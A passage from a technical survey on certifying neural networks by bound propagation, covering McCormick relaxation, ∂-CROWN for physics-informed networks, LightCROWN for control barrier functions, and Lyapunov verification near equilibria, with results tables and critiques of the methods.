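where Sₖ is the diagonal matrix of the slopes in layer k. Even if a tool has good lines for every slope, the product of two lines is a quadratic, which back-substitution cannot handle. The usual solution is McCormick relaxation. For a in [a_L, a_U] and b in [b_L, b_U], the product (a_U − a)(b − b_L) is never negative. Multiplying it out gives

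ab ≤ a_U b + b_L a − a_U b_L,

which is linear in a and b. Choosing other pairs of endpoints gives a second upper bound and two lower bounds.

Suppose a and b are the slopes of two tanh neurons in successive layers, and both pre-activations range over [0, 1]. When both pre-activations are 0.5, each slope is 0.786, and the linear bounds on it are 0.710 and 0.786. The true product ab is 0.619, but McCormick relaxation with these linear bounds gives a range of 0.420 to 0.697. One multiplication has widened the range from 0.077 to 0.277, and each further layer adds another multiplication.

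The error of the inequality above is exactly (a_U − a)(b − b_L), which is at most the product of the two widths. Both widths shrink in proportion to the region's radius, so the convergence order stays at two. Depth affects the constant, as it does for the output bounds.

### ∂-CROWN and physics-informed networks

Eiras, Bibi and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Error Certification for Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, combine these steps in ∂-CROWN, which they believe is the first framework for bounding the errors of general physics-informed networks. It works in four stages:

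1. CROWN bounds every pre-activation by linear functions of the input.
2. The tool encloses each σ′ between lines and multiplies through the layers with McCormick relaxation, which gives linear bounds on the first derivatives.
3. It does the same for the second derivatives, using lines for σ″ and the first-derivative bounds from the previous stage.
4. It relaxes the remaining products in the equation, such as v·vₓ, to obtain linear bounds on the residual.

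To express a pre-activation in terms of the input, the tool inserts the linear bounds stored in the first stage. Going back through all the earlier layers could give tighter bounds, but computation would then grow quadratically rather than linearly with depth.

The linear bounds on σ′ depend on which of its three convex or concave parts contain the endpoints of the interval, which gives six cases. σ″ has four such parts and ten cases. The rule for wide intervals can be loose. On [−1, 1], it mixes the upper bounds 1.153 + 0.733z and 1.153 − 0.733z, so every mixture equals 1.153 at z = 0, although σ′ never exceeds 1.

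The bounds over the whole domain are too loose to use, so the tool splits the domain into boxes. It estimates the residual's true range by sampling, then repeatedly splits the box whose certified bound is furthest from that estimate.

Eiras and colleagues tested four tanh networks whose only inputs are time and one space coordinate. The table gives the largest squared residual found by sampling and the certified upper bound after two million splits on a laptop. It lists network sizes as hidden layers times neurons per layer.

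| Equation | Network | 10,000 samples | 1,000,000 samples | Certified | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers | 8 × 20 | 0.0012 | 0.018 | 0.103 | 3.2 days |
| Schrödinger | 5 × 100 | 0.00073 | 0.00077 | 0.0056 | 14 days |
| Allen–Cahn | 6 × 40 | 10.74 | 10.76 | 10.84 | 7.8 days |
| Diffusion–sorption | 7 × 40 | 0.0011 | 21.09 | 21.34 | 28 days |

Sampling alone can miss large residuals. The diffusion–sorption network's residual looks negligible with 10,000 samples, but a million samples include a point where its square exceeds 21. The certificate proves that the maximum squared residual is not much larger than that.

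For the last two networks, the certified bound is within about 1% of the sampled maximum, partly because the residual is so large. The absolute gap for Allen–Cahn is 0.08, about the same as for Burgers, where the certified bound is almost six times the sampled maximum.

Checking the initial and boundary conditions is much faster than checking the residual because most of them involve only the network's output. For Burgers' equation, each condition took about two minutes or less to check, while the residual took more than three days. Training that network took about 13 minutes.

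A small residual also does not guarantee a small error in the solution. Eiras and colleagues found only an empirical correlation between the two. The Burgers network differed from a numerical solver by at most 0.004 at the sampled points. The Allen–Cahn network differed by up to 0.86 and the diffusion–sorption network by up to 0.99, about as large as the solutions.

They also gave several methods 10,000 seconds each on the Burgers residual:

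| Method | Splits | Certified squared residual |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 5,000,000 | 2,780 |
| LiRPA (goes back through all layers) | 19,000 | 178 |
| ∂-CROWN | 130,000 | 13.0 |
| ∂-CROWN with simpler lines for σ′ and σ″ | Not reported | 434 |

The simpler lines are constant wherever an interval contains both convex and concave parts. Using the full set of cases instead tightened the bound by a factor of 33, so the bound here depends heavily on how the derivatives are relaxed.

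Even so, 13.0 is about 700 times the sampled maximum. Between 130,000 and two million splits, the bound on |r| fell from 3.6 to 0.32, while sampling gives 0.13. The gap between the bound and the sampled value therefore shrank by a factor of about 19 while the number of boxes grew 15-fold. With two inputs, second-order convergence would shrink the gap by a factor of 15 if all the boxes shrank evenly, which roughly matches the measurements.

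Training on worst-case points lowered the sampled squared residual for Burgers' equation to 0.0036 and the certified one to 0.024. Eiras and colleagues expect looser bounds for equations with higher derivatives, because each derivative effectively makes the network deeper.

### LightCROWN and barrier functions

The condition for a barrier function contains only first derivatives, but it multiplies them by the system's dynamics. In *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025) bound both the derivatives and the dynamics with linear functions. They use McCormick relaxation to propagate linear bounds on σ′ through the layers, and again to bound the final product. If these bounds don't prove the condition on a region, the method divides the region further. They report that it handles larger networks than SMT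 solvers, which reason about the exact formulas.

LightCROWN, introduced in *Efficient Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions with Smooth Nonlinear Activations* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026), takes the simpler approach of bounding each slope by its exact range instead of by lines. For tanh, the smallest slope is at the end of the pre-activation interval further from zero, and the largest is at the nearer end, or is 1 if the interval contains zero. LightCROWN then uses interval arithmetic to carry these ranges backwards through the weights, which gives a range for every entry of the gradient, and multiplies those ranges by bounds on the dynamics.

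An exact range gives the tightest constant bounds on the slope, but it discards how the slope depends on the state. This doesn't loosen the bounds on [−1, 1], where the best lines are flat. On [0, 1], the lines are much closer together than the constants. The example network h has this second kind of interval, so using lines lowered its local Lipschitz constant from 0.400 to 0.150 at ε = 0.1.

Zhang and colleagues say their slope bounds are provably at least as tight as CROWN's. This claim applies to a version of CROWN that infers slope intervals from the lines that bound tanh itself, which they built as a baseline by removing the ReLU-specific parts of an earlier verifier. Their second baseline, BBV, is a branch-and-bound method that bounds the dynamics differently. They did not compare LightCROWN with Vertovec and colleagues' method or with auto_LiRPA, a bound-propagation library that already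 has a special relaxation for the derivative of tanh.

They tested barrier functions with one hidden tanh layer on three simulated systems:

- an inverted pendulum with two state variables and six hidden neurons
- a Dubins car, which moves in a plane with a heading, with three state variables and 64 neurons
- a planar quadrotor with six state variables and eight neurons.

The tools cover the boundary of the safe set with boxes and try to prove, on each box, that some allowed control input satisfies

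∇B·F + αB ≤ 0.

The test uses the upper bound of B on the box in place of B. This bound is positive because the boundary runs through the box, so a larger α makes the test stricter. The table shows the share of boxes verified for the car and the quadrotor, after ordinary and adversarial training.

| System and training | α | CROWN | BBV | LightCROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, ordinary | 0 | 83.4% | 84.1% | 86.0% |
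| Car, ordinary | 0.5 | 42.5% | 42.8% | 42.0% |
| Car, adversarial | 0 | 75.6% | 75.7% | 90.5% |
| Car, adversarial | 0.5 | 67.2% | 67.4% | 80.4% |
| Quadrotor, ordinary | 0 | 48.8% | 48.8% | 71.2% |
| Quadrotor, ordinary | 0.5 | 13.0% | 13.0% | 12.8% |
| Quadrotor, adversarial | 0 | 37.5% | 42.1% | 92.8% |
| Quadrotor, adversarial | 0.5 | 13.6% | 15.0% | 44.7% |

On the pendulum, all three methods verified about 91% of the boxes after ordinary training and 99% after adversarial training. LightCROWN's largest gains were on the adversarially trained quadrotor. It was also faster there at α = 0, finishing in 903 seconds compared with about 1,500 for each baseline. On the car, LightCROWN kept its advantage as the hidden layer grew. With 128 neurons and α = 0.5, it verified 78% of the boxes, compared with 53% for the baselines.

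A barrier function is valid only if the condition holds on every box, and none of the rates in the main comparison reaches 100%, so none of them certifies safety. LightCROWN labels a system "unsafe" when it can't verify a box after the allowed number of splits, but the cause may be a loose bound.

LightCROWN's slightly lower rates after ordinary training with α = 0.5 are hard to reconcile with the claim that its bounds are tighter. If its upper bound were never above CROWN's on the same box, it would verify every box that CROWN does. Zhang and colleagues explain this by saying that some of CROWN's bounds lie further below zero. But then CROWN's bound was sometimes lower, so the two implementations must differ in more than the tightness of their slope ranges.

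The search for boundary boxes is also unsound in general, because it keeps a box only if B has different signs at two of its corners. The boundary can enter and leave a box through one face without changing the sign at any corner. The risk is greatest for the quadrotor, whose grid has only six cells per dimension. The search would be sound if it bounded B over each box and discarded only the boxes whose bounds exclude zero.

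The experiments use networks with one hidden layer, so they do not test multiplying slopes from different layers, the step that loosens the bounds most. Zhang and colleagues suggest extending the method to activations such as Swish by also checking the points where the slope has a maximum or minimum. In deeper networks, this extension would require correcting their backward pass, which is valid only when slopes are never negative. For a slope in [−0.1, 1] and an incoming factor in [1, 2], it gives a lower bound of −0.1, but the product can be as low as −0.2.

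### Lyapunov functions near the equilibrium

Lyapunov conditions have a further difficulty, which better relaxations cannot remove. Both V and its rate of change are zero at the equilibrium, so the margin by which the condition holds vanishes there. Suppose that ∇V·F is about −λr² at distance r, and that the gap on a box of radius ε is Cε². The proof then succeeds only if

ε < r√(λ/C).

Halving the distance to the equilibrium halves the allowed box size, so the ring between r and r/2 needs about as many boxes as the ring between r/2 and r/4. The same is true of each smaller ring, so splitting alone never finishes.

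*Universal Approximation of Maximal Lyapunov Functions with Anchored Neural Networks* (2026) treats the neighbourhood of the equilibrium separately. There, the leading terms of the dynamics are homogeneous of some degree d, so they scale as rᵈ. Dividing the dynamics by rᵈ removes this scaling, and a bound on the remaining terms proves that V decreases in the whole inner region at once. Outside that region the margin is positive, and the condition can be checked with either dReal, an SMT solver for nonlinear functions, or α,β-CROWN. The network's architecture already guarantees that V is positive away from the equilibrium, so the tools only have to prove that V decreases and that the region it certifies stays inside the domain.

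α,β-CROWN can handle such conditions because it accepts any function written as a graph of elementary operations. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial, describes how to add the chain rule to the network's graph, so that the gradient becomes an ordinary part of the function to bound. The tool then applies branch and bound to the state space, running many parts in parallel on a GPU.
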